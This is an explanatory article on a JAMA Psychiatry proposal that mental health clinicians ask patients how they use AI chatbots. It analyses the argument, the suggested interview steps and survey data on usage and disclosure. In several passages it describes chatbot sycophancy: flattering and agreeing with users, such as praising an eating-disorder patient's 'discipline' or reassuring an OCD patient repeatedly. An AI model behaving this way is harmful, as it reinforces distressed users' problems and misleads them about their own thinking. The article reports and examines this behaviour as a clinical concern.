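# The JAMA Psychiatry proposal that clinicians ask patients about their AI use

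## What the paper says and the conversation it proposes

*Patients use AI-clinicians should ask how*, by Shaddy Saba and William Weeks, went online in April 2026 and appears in *JAMA Psychiatry*, volume 83, issue 5, pages 543–544. Saba and Weeks argue that everyone who treats mental health problems, including psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and counsellors, should routinely ask patients how they use artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots such as ChatGPT. They also outline how to hold the conversation. Clinicians already ask most patients about sleep, diet, exercise and alcohol, and the proposal would add AI use.

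The article makes an argument and reports no new trial or survey, though some of the coverage suggested otherwise. National Public Radio (NPR), the US public broadcaster, ran two pieces by its health correspondent Rhitu Chatterjee. Her written piece, *'How are you using AI?' Your therapist should ask you that question* (2026), on Aspen Public Radio, refers to "Saba's study", and her broadcast, *A new paper says mental health therapists should talk to patients*, calls Saba the "study author". *Addressing client AI use in therapy*, a help page for therapists at the US therapy company Rula, describes the article more accurately as "clinical commentary". The difference matters because a study could have shown that patients do better when clinicians ask, which nobody has shown yet. In *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of the literature on patients' chatbot use, Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues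 (2026) consider it reasonable to assess that use in routine care, but they class this approach as expert opinion, without evidence so far that it improves psychiatric outcomes.

The article's usage figures come from other people's surveys. Saba and Weeks cite an earlier survey for the finding that 22.2% of Americans aged 18 to 21 have sought mental health advice from AI. Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2026), a newsletter item from a centre that trains clinicians to treat military patients, reprints the article's opening paragraph and credits the finding to the article itself.

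Saba is an assistant professor at New York University's Silver School of Social Work and a licensed clinical social worker. He has more than ten years of clinical practice in mental health, substance use and chronic pain settings, according to *Shaddy K. Saba, PhD, LCSW*, his profile at CDUHR, the university's drug use research centre. Weeks is a physician and economist. He gave his affiliation as the AI for Good Lab, Microsoft's philanthropic research group, in Weeks and Lavista Ferres (2026), *How AI can be used to promote public and population health*, published in January. An older Microsoft profile describes him as the leader of the company's AI for Health work and medical director for Bing. He and Saba previously worked together on a 2025 paper about local economic distress and drug overdose deaths.

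Microsoft, Weeks's employer, sells the chatbot Copilot, so it has a commercial interest in how the public and the professions regard such products. It is hard to say which way this interest would bias the proposal, because a company might welcome clinicians staying neutral about chatbot use but not their warning patients about its risks, and the proposal asks for both.

### The clinical interview

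Mental health care depends on talk more than most of medicine does. No blood test or scan confirms depression or an anxiety disorder, so at a first appointment the clinician works from what the patient says and how the patient looks and behaves, sometimes with help from relatives or earlier records. Clinicians call the systematic part of this work "history taking." It usually starts with the problem that brought the patient in, including when it began, what makes it worse, and what the patient has already tried. The clinician then asks about earlier episodes and treatments, physical illness and medication, family history, and daily life, including work, money, home, relationships, sleep, alcohol, and drugs. At some point the clinician asks directly about suicide. Many practices send out an intake form beforehand because all this has to fit into about an hour.

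Saba and Weeks propose asking about AI use as a routine question about ordinary life, not as a screening test. A screening test is a standard set of questions with a cut-off that researchers have checked against diagnoses, and a score above the cut-off means that the patient probably has a particular problem. Routine questions, such as how patients sleep or who they live with, have no score. Clinicians ask them of every patient to get a picture of the person's days, and the answers may or may not turn out to matter. "We're not saying that AI use is good or bad," Saba said in the Aspen Public Radio article, and he said the same of substance use and of asking a friend for advice.

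The AI history is the part of the interview that covers whether, how and why a patient uses AI. It does not need a separate section, because it fits naturally where a clinician asks what the patient has already tried or whom the patient turns to in a bad week. But neither question mentions chatbots, and many patients would not think of one as an answer.

### The chatbots, and why they tend to agree

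The chatbots run on large language models, which learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text and use them to produce replies piece by piece. The best known are general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which can help with many kinds of requests, including recipes, tax forms and panic attacks. Companion chatbots such as Replika offer a continuing personal relationship with a named character that remembers some things about the user. Purpose-built mental health chatbots such as Wysa deliver psychological exercises or support.

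These labels describe what a company meant to build, but people also use the products in other ways. They confide in ChatGPT as they might in a companion, and they ask it for exercises that a purpose-built product would offer. It answers questions about health in the same confident tone as questions about cooking. Nadkarni, Faust and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health*, a guide for primary care clinicians, warn that patients may mistake the output for professional advice and have no way to judge its accuracy or biases.

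Much of the worry about chatbots as confidants concerns sycophancy, their tendency to agree with and flatter users instead of questioning what they say. This tendency comes largely from training. Developers first train a model to predict text, which leaves it able to continue a passage but poor at conversation. They then have people compare alternative replies and mark the one they like better, and tune the model towards replies of that sort. People tend to like warmth and agreement, at least at the moment of rating, so the model learns to agree as well as to help. Commercial incentives also favour agreement, since users come back to a product they find pleasant.

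A chatbot also has only the user's side of the story, whereas a friend might know the other person involved. Someone describing a quarrel with a sister usually blames the sister, and a reply that takes this account at face value will side with the user even if the model isn't especially prone to flattery.

Rula tells its therapists that companies engineer AI "to please the user and maximize agreement". That probably overstates the intention. Much of the agreement is a side effect of tuning models for approval, developers have worked to reduce it, and its strength varies by model. But the effect on a distressed user can be the same whatever the intention. In *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*, a June 2026 news release from the American Psychological Association, chief executive Arthur Evans called widely available chatbots "supportive to a fault".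 (The association represents US psychologists and is separate from the American Psychiatric Association, which represents psychiatrists.) In the same release, the association advises users to prompt a chatbot to challenge their thinking or offer another view, which makes sense only if the tendency is real and users can partly offset it.

### The argument

As premises and a conclusion, the case runs as follows.

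1. Many patients use chatbots for mental health support.
2. Professional guidance deals mostly with clinicians' own use of AI, and less with how to talk to patients about theirs.
3. A patient's use of a chatbot shows what the patient needs, and sometimes what the patient is avoiding.
4. Clinicians already have the skills to ask about it.
5. So clinicians should ask, as a routine part of care.

The claims about numbers, guidance and skills are in the article's opening paragraph, reprinted by the Center for Deployment Psychology, which ends by calling such conversations "essential". Saba made the claim about needs and avoidance in the interviews with Chatterjee. Rula attributes a related point to the article itself, that many patients tell an AI thoughts they are at first too ashamed to tell a clinician.

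Saba and Weeks cite surveys in which 13.1% of young Americans, and nearly half of adults with mental health conditions who use language models, had turned to AI for support. The smaller figure is enough to support their argument, because a clinician who sees twenty young people a week would expect two or three of them to have used AI this way.

The claim about guidance was fair when they wrote it but soon became outdated. A document from the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board is a good example of the guidance they had in mind. It covers ways a therapist might use AI, including risk assessment, diagnosis, session transcripts, treatment plans, and bots that conduct intake or even deliver talking therapy. It lists overreliance by patients among the dangers, but in connection with tools a therapist has chosen, which is a different problem from a patient talking to ChatGPT at night for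 six months without anyone's recommendation.

By April 2026 there was already one exception to the lack of guidance, a health advisory that the American Psychological Association had issued in November 2025. Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the association, told Aspen Public Radio that the article's recommendations were "very aligned" with it. InsideHook's *Therapists Should Ask Patients About Their AI Use, New Paper Advises* quotes the advisory as accepting chatbots alongside therapy as a "supportive adjunct, not substitute". More guidance has appeared since then. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, a policy brief of May 2026, recommends that clinicians ask about AI proactively and without judgement. ADAA, the Anxiety and Depression Association of America, has drawn up an assessment framework for patients who disclose chatbot use. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’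 Use of AI*, from September 2026, turns what it calls "emerging recommendations" into a set of interview questions. Clinicians now have several versions of this conversation to choose from, but experts wrote all of them, and the agreement among them is not a test of whether the conversation works.

The third premise is the most important clinically. Saba describes the clinician's task as finding out "why they are seeking help from an AI system", and what the system does and does not do for them. Wright gave Chatterjee the example of a client with marital trouble who doesn't talk openly with the spouse about what each of them needs. The client goes to a chatbot instead, either to have those needs met or to avoid the difficult conversation. A therapist who knows this can help the client plan a safe conversation with the spouse and explain why a chatbot will not meet those needs.

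Wright's case is hypothetical, and it could easily be read the other way. In Saba's example, someone who expects a tough conversation with a boss or a friend rehearses it by asking a chatbot how to approach it. The husband or wife in Wright's example might also be rehearsing, perhaps in much the same words. So a clinician learns little from knowing only that a patient consults a chatbot about a relationship. It matters more whether the talk with the spouse then takes place, and whether the chatbot made it easier to start or easier to put off. This is a good reason to ask *how* patients use AI, the question in the article's title, rather than *whether* they use it.

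Tom Insel, a psychiatrist and former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, described a second kind of information to Chatterjee. He said people tell chatbots things they cannot tell other people because they worry so much about judgement. The NPR pieces give the example of suicidal thoughts, which a patient may hide from a therapist who needs to know about them to keep the patient safe. This is the strongest reason anyone in the coverage gave for asking, because the chatbot conversation may contain something that a competent interview missed. But a patient who went to a chatbot out of fear of judgement may also fear being judged for using it, and a clinician's question does not remove that fear by itself. Most of the techniques in the proposed conversation are meant to get around this fear.

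The policy brief *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* goes further than Saba did. It describes the chatbot as an "artificial third" in the therapy room, at times a rival to the therapist, and suggests that the patient's relationship with it can reveal something about trust and dependency in the therapy itself. This approach will be familiar to therapists who already treat their own relationship with the patient as material for therapy. It will be less useful to a psychiatrist with twenty minutes to review medication. The simpler version of the premise, that people's requests for help show what they want help with, is enough for the argument.

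Saba and Weeks have a good case that clinicians already have the skills to ask about AI use. The conversation requires curiosity, a neutral tone, and letting the patient speak first. Anyone who has learned to ask about cannabis without judgment can do it, and the proposal reflects Saba's years in substance use settings. Clinicians trained in motivational interviewing, a counselling style that grew out of work with problem drinkers, will recognise the sequence: establish that the subject is safe to discuss, explore what the behaviour does for the person before its downsides, and ask permission before giving information.

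The premise holds for the opening questions but gets weaker as the conversation moves on to risks, because understanding the answers takes some familiarity with the technology. Cami Winkelspecht, a psychologist in Wilmington, Delaware, who sees mostly children and adolescents, told Aspen Public Radio that she had to get to know the technology before she could support clients who asked about it. Kahlon and colleagues call for training so that practitioners can recognise sycophancy. A clinician who has never used a companion chatbot can ask about one but may not know what to make of a patient's distress when an update changes the character's personality.

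The listed premises show that the information is worth having, but they would equally support a more modest rule, that clinicians should take an interest when a patient brings AI up. The case for asking everyone also relies on two unstated assumptions, that patients often will not bring it up and that asking takes little time. Sentio, a training institution for marriage and family therapists, reports from its own research that most patients do not mention AI use unprompted, sometimes out of shame but more often because it does not occur to them that a therapist would want to know. That supports the first assumption. The second depends on how much clinicians ask. One opening question to every patient takes half a minute, and a clinician can keep the rest for those who say yes. A full AI history for every new patient would displace something else from a crowded hour, and the argument does not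 show that this would be worthwhile.

### The conversation, step by step

The written NPR article gives the authors' suggestions in order, and two later adaptations keep that order. Rula credits its five steps to Saba and Weeks. The American Psychological Association published a feature by Zara Abrams, "Discussing AI use in therapy". According to Sentio, it sets out four steps adapted from a recent *JAMA Psychiatry* paper, almost certainly this one. The sample sentences differ, and Rula wrote the ones on its page.

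The clinician first says that chatbot use is common, then asks about the patient's own use. Saba told Aspen Public Radio that a clinician could say, "I'm hearing from a lot of people that they're using things like ChatGPT," mention emotional support as the purpose, and then ask, "Is that the case for you? Have you tried that?" Clinicians use the same approach for drinking, sex and other embarrassing subjects, because it is easier for patients to admit to something after hearing that many others do it. Saba favors a neutral tone because clients who feel judged will not want to work with the clinician on this or anything else.

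Small differences in wording will affect who says yes. Saba asks about "emotional support". The version in Abrams's feature refers to mental health support, and Rula's refers to processing stress or looking for coping strategies between sessions. Someone who spent an evening with a chatbot drafting a message to an estranged father may not think any of these descriptions applies, though a therapist would want to hear about it. ChatGPT is a useful example because nearly everyone knows it, but naming it could lead a patient who uses a companion chatbot to honestly answer no. A broader opening question, about any use of AI to think through personal matters, would catch more but would also bring up many irrelevant uses, such as recipes and homework. Nobody has compared the wordings with patients, so clinicians have to use their own judgement.

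If the answer is yes, the clinician next asks what has been helpful. Saba recommends specific questions here, so that the clinician learns how the patient really uses the tool. The order matters because a patient who half expects disapproval and hears first about drawbacks will conclude that the neutral opening was a trick. The answers are also clinically informative, because what a patient values in a chatbot is often what the patient lacks elsewhere, such as someone awake at three in the morning or a listener who does not get tired of the subject. Sentio's summary of Abrams's feature lists uses that each point to a different unmet need: confidant, relationship coach, journal that answers back, and coach for coping skills.

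Some of the answers may be good news. Insel told Aspen Public Radio that a chatbot can complement therapy, for instance when a patient uses it to decide which topics to bring to a session or to vent about the day. He said therapy and chatbots "could be aligned to work together". A clinician who hears about such use has no reason to discourage it and may want to build on it.

Clinicians would then ask whether anything the chatbot said has been unhelpful or troubling. Abrams's feature suggests "Have any responses been less helpful or made you feel worse?", which patients can answer without conceding that their chatbot use as a whole is a mistake. Saba told Chatterjee he worries that people who go back and forth with a chatbot pick up ideas about what might help them, and that some of those ideas will be poor.

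Asking about unhelpful responses can only bring out what the patient noticed, so it may miss sycophancy. Patients will notice a cold reply or a wrong fact about their medication, but they are much less likely to notice agreement, because it feels like help. Someone with an eating disorder whose chatbot has been praising their discipline may sincerely report that every response was useful. A patient's report of no unhelpful responses is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot has done no harm, and the clinician may learn more from the earlier answers about what helped. If the patient always valued reassurance, or always valued being told that the other person was in the wrong, the clinician has a reason to follow up.

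The clinician then offers to explain some risks. In Saba and Weeks's proposal the patient can decline, and both Rula and Abrams's feature also have the clinician ask permission. One risk is to privacy, because many AI companies use conversations to train their models. Rula adds that chatbots can present false information with complete confidence and are unsuitable in a crisis.

The other main risk is that a patient comes to treat the chatbot as a therapist. Insel told Chatterjee that talking to a chatbot about one's mental health is "the opposite of therapy in so many ways", because chatbots affirm and may be sycophantic, whereas "Therapy is there to help you change and to challenge you". Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* also cites experts who find chatbots' design "antithetical" to mental health care.

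Calling a chatbot the opposite of therapy overstates the contrast. Good therapists affirm patients a great deal, especially early on, and some forms of supportive therapy consist of little else. But a therapist affirms with a purpose and can stop when affirmation begins to make the problem worse. If a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder repeatedly asks whether the door is locked, each reassurance strengthens the need for the next. A therapist will eventually decline to give it, while a chatbot may go on giving it all night. Explaining this to patients is better than telling them their chatbot is the opposite of therapy, which someone who has just described finding real comfort in it will struggle to believe. This reading would also make Insel's two remarks consistent, since a chatbot can help with some of what surrounds therapy, such as venting and sorting topics, but does badly when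 the patient needs someone to disagree.

Finally, the clinician invites the patient to keep talking about their AI use and to bring in the conversations themselves. Saba told Chatterjee that if clients bring them into the therapy room, "in increasing detail even", there is potentially a "treasure trove of information". He seems to mean the actual exchanges, or a good part of them. That would fix the weakness in the earlier steps, because a clinician who can read both sides of a conversation does not depend on the patient to have noticed the flattery. The text also preserves the patient's own words from the night of the quarrel or the panic, whereas an account in the next session would be a week old and tidier. Rula suggests that therapist and client look at prompts and responses together. In Sentio's summary of Abrams's feature, the clinician coaches the patient to write prompts that invite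 disagreement.

This step is the most demanding for both patient and clinician. Patients may have written to a chatbot precisely because no one would read what they wrote, and a clinician who asks to see it too early or too eagerly turns private writing into evidence. "Increasing" is probably the important word in Saba's remark. The patient might begin by describing an exchange, later read out a few lines, and perhaps never hand over the phone.

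It is unclear how much of this clinicians will use in practice. When the article appeared, Winkelspecht was already thinking of adding questions about social media and AI to her intake form, and she told Aspen Public Radio that she welcomed the article's sample questions. The subject had come up in her practice because, over the past year, more clients and their parents had asked her how to use AI for schoolwork tasks such as brainstorming without breaking a school's honour code. Those conversations led her to think that therapists and parents know too little about what children do on their phones.

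An intake form is the easiest way to ask everyone, and Abrams's feature also recommends asking at intake. The form can cover the first step, including a line saying that many people use these tools. It cannot follow up on the answer, so a clinician still needs to ask what helped and what did not. In a practice like Winkelspecht's, a parent often fills in the form and may not know that the child has been talking to a chatbot.

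## How many patients use chatbots for mental health

Saba and Weeks take their usage figures from two early 2025 surveys, one of young Americans in general and the other of adults who already used AI. Neither measured use among patients specifically. Later studies have looked at groups closer to the people clinicians see, and the closest is from a German clinic that asked new patients at their first visit whether they used chatbots for mental health.

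### The two surveys behind the article

In *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025) estimated that 13.1% of people aged 12 to 21 had sought "advice or help" from generative AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous. About two-thirds of these users did so at least monthly. The researchers contacted 2,125 people in February and March 2025 through two panels that recruit US households at random, and 1,058 took part. They explained to respondents what generative AI is, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Snapchat's My AI as examples, and weighted the answers to match the population.

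The researchers worded their question plainly so that twelve-year-olds would understand it, but this made it broad. A boy who once asked ChatGPT what to do about a friend who had stopped speaking to him counts as a user, and so does a student with severe depression who writes to it every night. The researchers call all of this "mental health advice," and Saba and Weeks adopted the term. McBain and colleagues also had no information about diagnoses, so their survey does not measure how common such use is among young people in treatment.

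The figure of 22.2% for those aged 18 to 21 is based on only 147 people. Sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 16% to 29%, and McBain and colleagues advise caution. This group also strongly affects the overall result, because it makes up 14% of the respondents but is weighted to represent 37% of the population. The weights imply a figure of about 8% for those aged 12 to 17, which is a better guide than the overall 13% for a clinician who treats schoolchildren. These numbers are probably out of date, since a November 2025 follow-up, which Kahlon and colleagues summarise, found 19.2% overall with slightly different wording.

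The figure from England is much lower: only 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary school students reported using chatbots for mental health support (Dolan, 2026, *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*). Wording probably explains part of the gap, since a teenager who remembers asking a chatbot for advice when angry may not think of that as mental health support.

The adult figure comes from Sentio, which trains therapists. In *Large Language Models as Mental Health Resources*, Rousmaniere, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 499 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. To qualify, people had to report an ongoing mental health condition and to have used at least one language model in the past year. Of those who qualified, 48.7% had used one for psychological support during that year.

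This is not a share of all patients, because the second entry rule excluded people who had never used a chatbot. Including them would have lowered the figure. Respondents also reported their own conditions and did not have to be in treatment.

Saba and Weeks correctly state that everyone in Rousmaniere's sample already used AI, but other papers leave this out. Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, describe the sample only as people with an ongoing psychological condition. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) states that nearly half of all US adults with ongoing conditions experiment with language models for therapeutic support, a figure that probably comes second-hand from the same survey. Sentio University's own announcement (2025) gives the restriction in the text, but its headline, *ChatGPT may be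 the largest provider of mental health support*, encourages the broader reading.

### New patients at a German clinic

Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, studied adults making their first visit to the psychotherapy outpatient unit of a university hospital in Essen between October 2025 and March 2026. They included patients in the order they came, so the sample does not favour people with an interest in technology, and all had at least one diagnosed mental disorder. Of the 812 patients who answered the question "have you used an AI chatbot to consult it about mental health?" on the clinic's questionnaire, 245 (30.1%) said yes. The question had no time limit, and ChatGPT was the only example given.

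Another 236 patients skipped the question. Diel and colleagues estimated from age, sex and diagnosis that 29.5% of them would have been users, which suggests that the missing answers do not distort the result much. But their model could not account for embarrassment, which could lead patients who confide in a chatbot to skip the question.

Nearly all users chose general-purpose chatbots. Of the 241 who answered a question about which system they had used, 150 named ChatGPT and 26 named Gemini, while 54 did not specify one. DeepSeek and Perplexity had three users each. Very few named a chatbot built for mental health. The example in the question may have brought ChatGPT to mind first, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

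Diel and colleagues also asked how often patients had consulted a chatbot about their mental health in the past three months. Of the 217 users who answered, 31.8% said once, 54.4% weekly and 13.8% daily. "Weekly" combines "once a week" and "several times a week", and most of that group chose the latter. The form had no option between a single use and once a week, and none for people who had stopped, so some occasional and lapsed users probably chose the closest option. About 18% of all 812 patients were consulting a chatbot at least weekly, and about 4% daily.

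In the study, 46% of patients under 30 had consulted a chatbot about their mental health, compared with 10% of those aged 60 and over. Among patients whose sex was recorded, 34% of women and 19% of men had done so. Patients with anxiety disorders were more likely than others to use chatbots this way, even after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Patients with eating disorders also had a high rate of use, but mainly because they were younger.

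### AI users and adults in general

Dorit Hadar Shoval and fellow psychologists in Israel found almost the same percentage in a quite different group. According to *Каждый третий пользователь обращается к ИИ за психологической помощью* (2026), on the Russian-language news site NEWSru.co.il, they surveyed 584 Israelis aged 18 to 70 through an online panel in November 2025. All had used ChatGPT, Gemini or a similar system at least once in the past year. The preprint, *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, reports that 29.3% had turned to these systems for emotional support or coping advice, rising to 47.0% among people with severe distress. The researchers counted anyone who had done so even once, and they did not measure whether the advice helped.

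The study appeared in a journal in autumn 2026, and *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) correctly presented the result as a share of users. The 47% is close to the 48.7% that Rousmaniere and colleagues found, and both figures describe AI users who are unwell or distressed. Similar results from two surveys in different countries make "about half" more believable, but only for this group.

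The share is much smaller among adults in general. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support. Among those under 30, it was one in five (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). That is close to McBain's 22.2% for a narrower age group, which makes McBain's small sample less concerning.

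Other surveys of US adults have produced higher figures. Stade and colleagues reported 24% in *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health*, using a sample that matched the population by age, sex and race. Michiko Ueda of Syracuse University and her co-authors surveyed young and middle-aged adults online for *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*. According to Bernaerts and colleagues, who cite that survey, 35% used AI for mental health support at least once a week.

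Wording probably explains some of this spread, because "emotional support" is narrower than "mental health". Someone who asks a chatbot about antidepressant side effects would say yes to a question about mental health and no to one about emotional support. Recruitment also matters, because Pew selects its panel members at random, while people who sign up for online surveys tend to spend more time with technology.

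Pew's figure is the safest of these to use for the general population, though it may be a little low because people under-report habits that others disapprove of. In a later Pew survey, 36% of Americans thought chatbots hurt people who use them for depression more than they help, and 17% thought they help more than they hurt, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026).

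### One group of users, several percentages

Much of the disagreement between these figures comes from their different denominators. *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 51% of US adults do not use chatbots. In a group of 1,000 US adults who match Pew's results, about 490 use chatbots and 100 use them for emotional support. Those 100 people are 10% of the adults and about 20% of the chatbot users.

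If 200 of the 1,000 have a mental health condition and use chatbots at the same rate as everyone else, 98 of them are chatbot users. If Rousmaniere's 48.7% applies to those 98, 48 have used a chatbot for support. That is about half of the chatbot users with a condition, but only about a quarter of all 200 people with one.

| Out of | Number using a chatbot for support | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 adults | 100 | 10% |
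| The 490 adults who use chatbots | 100 | 20% |
| The 98 chatbot users with a mental health condition | 48 | 49% |
| All 200 adults with a mental health condition | 48 | 24% |
| 812 new patients with a diagnosis, asked directly by Diel and colleagues | 245 | 30% |

The number 200 just makes the arithmetic easy, and any other number would also give 24%. The result depends more on the assumption that people with mental health conditions use chatbots at the same rate as other adults. If they use them more, the true share is higher. The two US surveys were also a year apart and asked different questions, so the 24% is a rough estimate, but it is still far closer than 49% to what Diel and colleagues measured.

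A clinician deciding whether to ask needs to know how common chatbot use is among people who come for treatment, and the German study is the only one here that measured this. If its result carries over, about three in ten new patients will say yes, and perhaps two of those three will be using a chatbot every week. A clinician who relied on Pew's 10% would expect too few patients to say yes, and one who relied on "nearly half" would expect too many. The American Psychological Association's figure of 77%, which Kahlon and colleagues cite, is the share of psychologists who have treated at least one such patient. A psychologist with a full caseload could easily have done so even if few patients used AI.

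Diel and colleagues collected their data at one hospital in western Germany, and rates elsewhere will depend heavily on who attends. A university counselling service might find that close to half its clients have used a chatbot for mental health support, while a service for older adults might find one in ten. The numbers have probably risen since data collection ended in March 2026. But the argument's first premise, that many patients use chatbots this way, holds without the larger figures that people often quote.

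### What people use chatbots for, and why

People mostly use chatbots for common problems. In the US study by Rousmaniere and colleagues, 73% of those who used a language model for support sought help with anxiety, 63% wanted personal advice and 60% wanted help with depression. About a third used one to feel less lonely, and a similar number to practise communication skills, according to Sentio University. Among the 73 Belgian psychology students whom Bernaerts and colleagues surveyed, 77% had talked to a chatbot about personal concerns and 58% about their social lives, but only 12% used one for company.

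The German patients described similar uses and some more worrying ones. Of the hundred who described their experience in their own words, sixteen had used a chatbot to make sense of a complicated situation, such as a conflict with someone, and thirteen to learn about a psychological problem. Seventeen had turned to one in acute distress or with suicidal thoughts. Four described counting calories or planning weight loss in connection with an eating disorder. The patients who chose to write were older than the other users and used chatbots more regularly, so these numbers are not estimates for chatbot users in general.

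Diel and colleagues also asked whether patients had ever used a chatbot in a personal crisis. Of the 197 users who answered, 121 had, and two-thirds of those said it had not helped. Patients decided for themselves what counted as a crisis, and could rate the chatbot only as helpful or not helpful. Even so, the result contrasts sharply with McBain's survey, in which 93% of the young Americans who had asked AI for advice when sad, angry or nervous found it at least somewhat helpful. Users seem to find chatbots much more helpful for everyday unhappiness than for emergencies.

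Availability is the reason people give most often for turning to a chatbot. In Sentio's survey, 90% cited accessibility and 70% affordability. Of the Belgian students, 63% chose constant availability, 47% said it was easier to talk to a chatbot than to a real person, and 33% valued anonymity. Only 19% said they used chatbots because they were free or cheaper than professional services. Differences in what people pay for care may explain why the Americans cited cost so much more often, but the comparison is weak because the Belgian respondents were all students and chose from a different list of reasons.

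The effect of waiting times is harder to isolate. Kahlon and colleagues point out that a psychiatric appointment can take several weeks to arrange, which probably has some effect on chatbot use. But "accessibility" as a survey answer could come from someone on a waiting list or from someone who has a therapist and can't sleep at two in the morning, and a shorter waiting list would help only the first person.

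The evidence on fear of judgement is mixed. Nearly half the Belgian students found a chatbot easier to talk to than a person, and some of Sentio's respondents with social anxiety wrote much the same. But in *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, Hadar Shoval and her colleagues found that people who were uncomfortable with closeness were less likely to seek support from AI, after accounting for their level of distress. Perhaps people who dislike confiding in others also avoid confiding in a machine, while those who fear judgement may badly want to talk to someone and choose a chatbot because it seems least likely to judge them.

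### Alongside care or instead of it

Saba and Weeks write that people use AI "likely between sessions and sometimes instead of clinical care altogether", but give no figure for either. In the German study, 32% of patients who were in psychotherapy at the time had consulted a chatbot about their mental health, compared with 30% of those who had been in therapy before and 27% of those who had never had it. (The paper labels the first two groups the other way round, but only the labels used here fit its total of 245 users.) The differences are small enough to be due to chance.

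Diel and colleagues plausibly conclude that patients use chatbots both to replace care and to complement it. But they asked about use at any time in a patient's life, so someone now in therapy may have talked to ChatGPT only while waiting for a place. Similarly, Sentio found that 87% of those who used language models for support had also had human therapy, but that therapy could have been years earlier. The Belgian figures are more useful here because Bernaerts and colleagues separated past from present treatment. Of the students who used chatbots for their mental health, 29% were in psychological treatment at the time and another 29% had been in the past.

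Whether people use chatbots alongside other help or instead of it seems to vary by group. In *Why Some Seek AI, Others Seek Therapists* (2025), students treated generative AI as a complement to other help, while adults in a national sample approached it as a substitute. Students often have a counselling service on campus, and many other adults have nothing comparable. Dolan reports that nearly all the school students in England who used chatbots for support were also getting help from friends, family or professionals, but about two-thirds of them still wanted more.

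None of these surveys can show how many people would have sought treatment without a chatbot. To find out, researchers would have to follow people over time and see who never made an appointment. Studies in clinics are especially unsuited to this because they miss anyone who has completely replaced care with a chatbot. Clinicians are more likely to see patients who have partly replaced it, such as one who put off the first appointment for a year because ChatGPT seemed to be enough, or one who comes every week but now discusses certain subjects only with the chatbot.

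## Whether patients tell their clinicians and whether clinicians ask

Limited evidence suggests that most patients who use chatbots don't mention it to their clinicians unprompted, so a routine question could reveal use that clinicians would otherwise miss. In a Belgian survey, 64% of chatbot users who were seeing a therapist had not told the therapist. A better-known American figure, that 63% of young users have told no one, measures whether they told anyone at all rather than whether patients told their therapists.

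### Young people who have told no one

McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) report a US survey in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, published in *JAMA Pediatrics*. In November 2025 they invited 1,727 people aged 12 to 21 to take the survey online, and 1,009 responded. RAND, a US research institute, had recruited the respondents' households at random for its survey panel. Among the 19.2% who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, 63.3% had told nobody, 28.0% had told a friend, and 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician.

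Of the 184 users in the researchers' analysis, 130 had not talked to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months. Most therefore had no recent conversation of this kind in which to mention their chatbot use, so the 63.3% figure is not the share of patients who hide it from clinicians.

The figure also counts telling anyone as disclosure, so a girl who told her best friend but not her psychiatrist is among those who disclosed. Because physicians are grouped with parents and teachers, the share of users who told a physician is unknown, though it can't exceed 16.4%. Among young people who have a clinician, the share who don't tell that clinician could be higher or lower than 63%.

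In the survey, 27.7% of the young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health had asked a chatbot for advice. Their odds of having done so were 1.9 times those of other young people, after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and where they lived. Distress probably leads people both to talk to physicians and to ask chatbots for advice. The young people clinicians see at appointments are therefore more likely than their peers to have chatbot use to report.

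But users who had talked to a physician were no more likely to have told anyone about the chatbot (adjusted odds ratio 1.01, where 1 means no difference). With so few users, the true value could lie between 0.43 and 2.35, so a real effect in either direction may have gone unnoticed. McBain and colleagues don't report whether any physician had raised the subject. The result is weak evidence that an ordinary conversation about mental health does not by itself lead patients to mention chatbot use.

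Many adults have no clinician to tell about their chatbot use. KFF Health News describes a poll by the health policy organisation KFF in which nearly 60% of adults who had used a chatbot for mental health did not follow up with a professional. Any percentage of users who have not told a clinician depends on whether it includes these people.

### Patients who have a therapist

In a Belgian survey by Bernaerts and colleagues, 35 (83%) of the 42 students who were seeing or had once seen a therapist or counsellor had not told that person about their chatbot use.

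With only 42 people, sampling error alone could put the true figure between about 69% and 92%. They were first-year applied psychology students at a single institution, who took part for course credit. More than two-thirds of all 73 students in the survey rarely talked to a chatbot about their mental health, and none did so daily. Some may have had no strong reason to tell a counsellor, for example if they had only asked ChatGPT about exam nerves twice in a term.

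Half of the 42 had already finished treatment, and most of the 73 students had been using chatbots this way for a year or less. Some may therefore have finished therapy before they had any chatbot use to mention.

The researchers' other sample, 276 members of the Belgian public, is more useful because it separates current patients from former ones. Of the 111 in treatment, 71 (64%) had not told their therapist, compared with 88% of former patients. This gap would be expected if some former patients started using chatbots only after therapy ended, so 64% is the better guide for a clinician considering current patients. People in this sample also used chatbots more than the students did, with 43% talking to one about their mental health at least weekly, so it is less likely that they stayed silent because they had nothing to tell.

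Bernaerts and colleagues recruited these volunteers through LinkedIn, newspaper and magazine articles, and lectures. People embarrassed enough to hide their chatbot use from a therapist might not have answered a public call about it, in which case 64% is too low.

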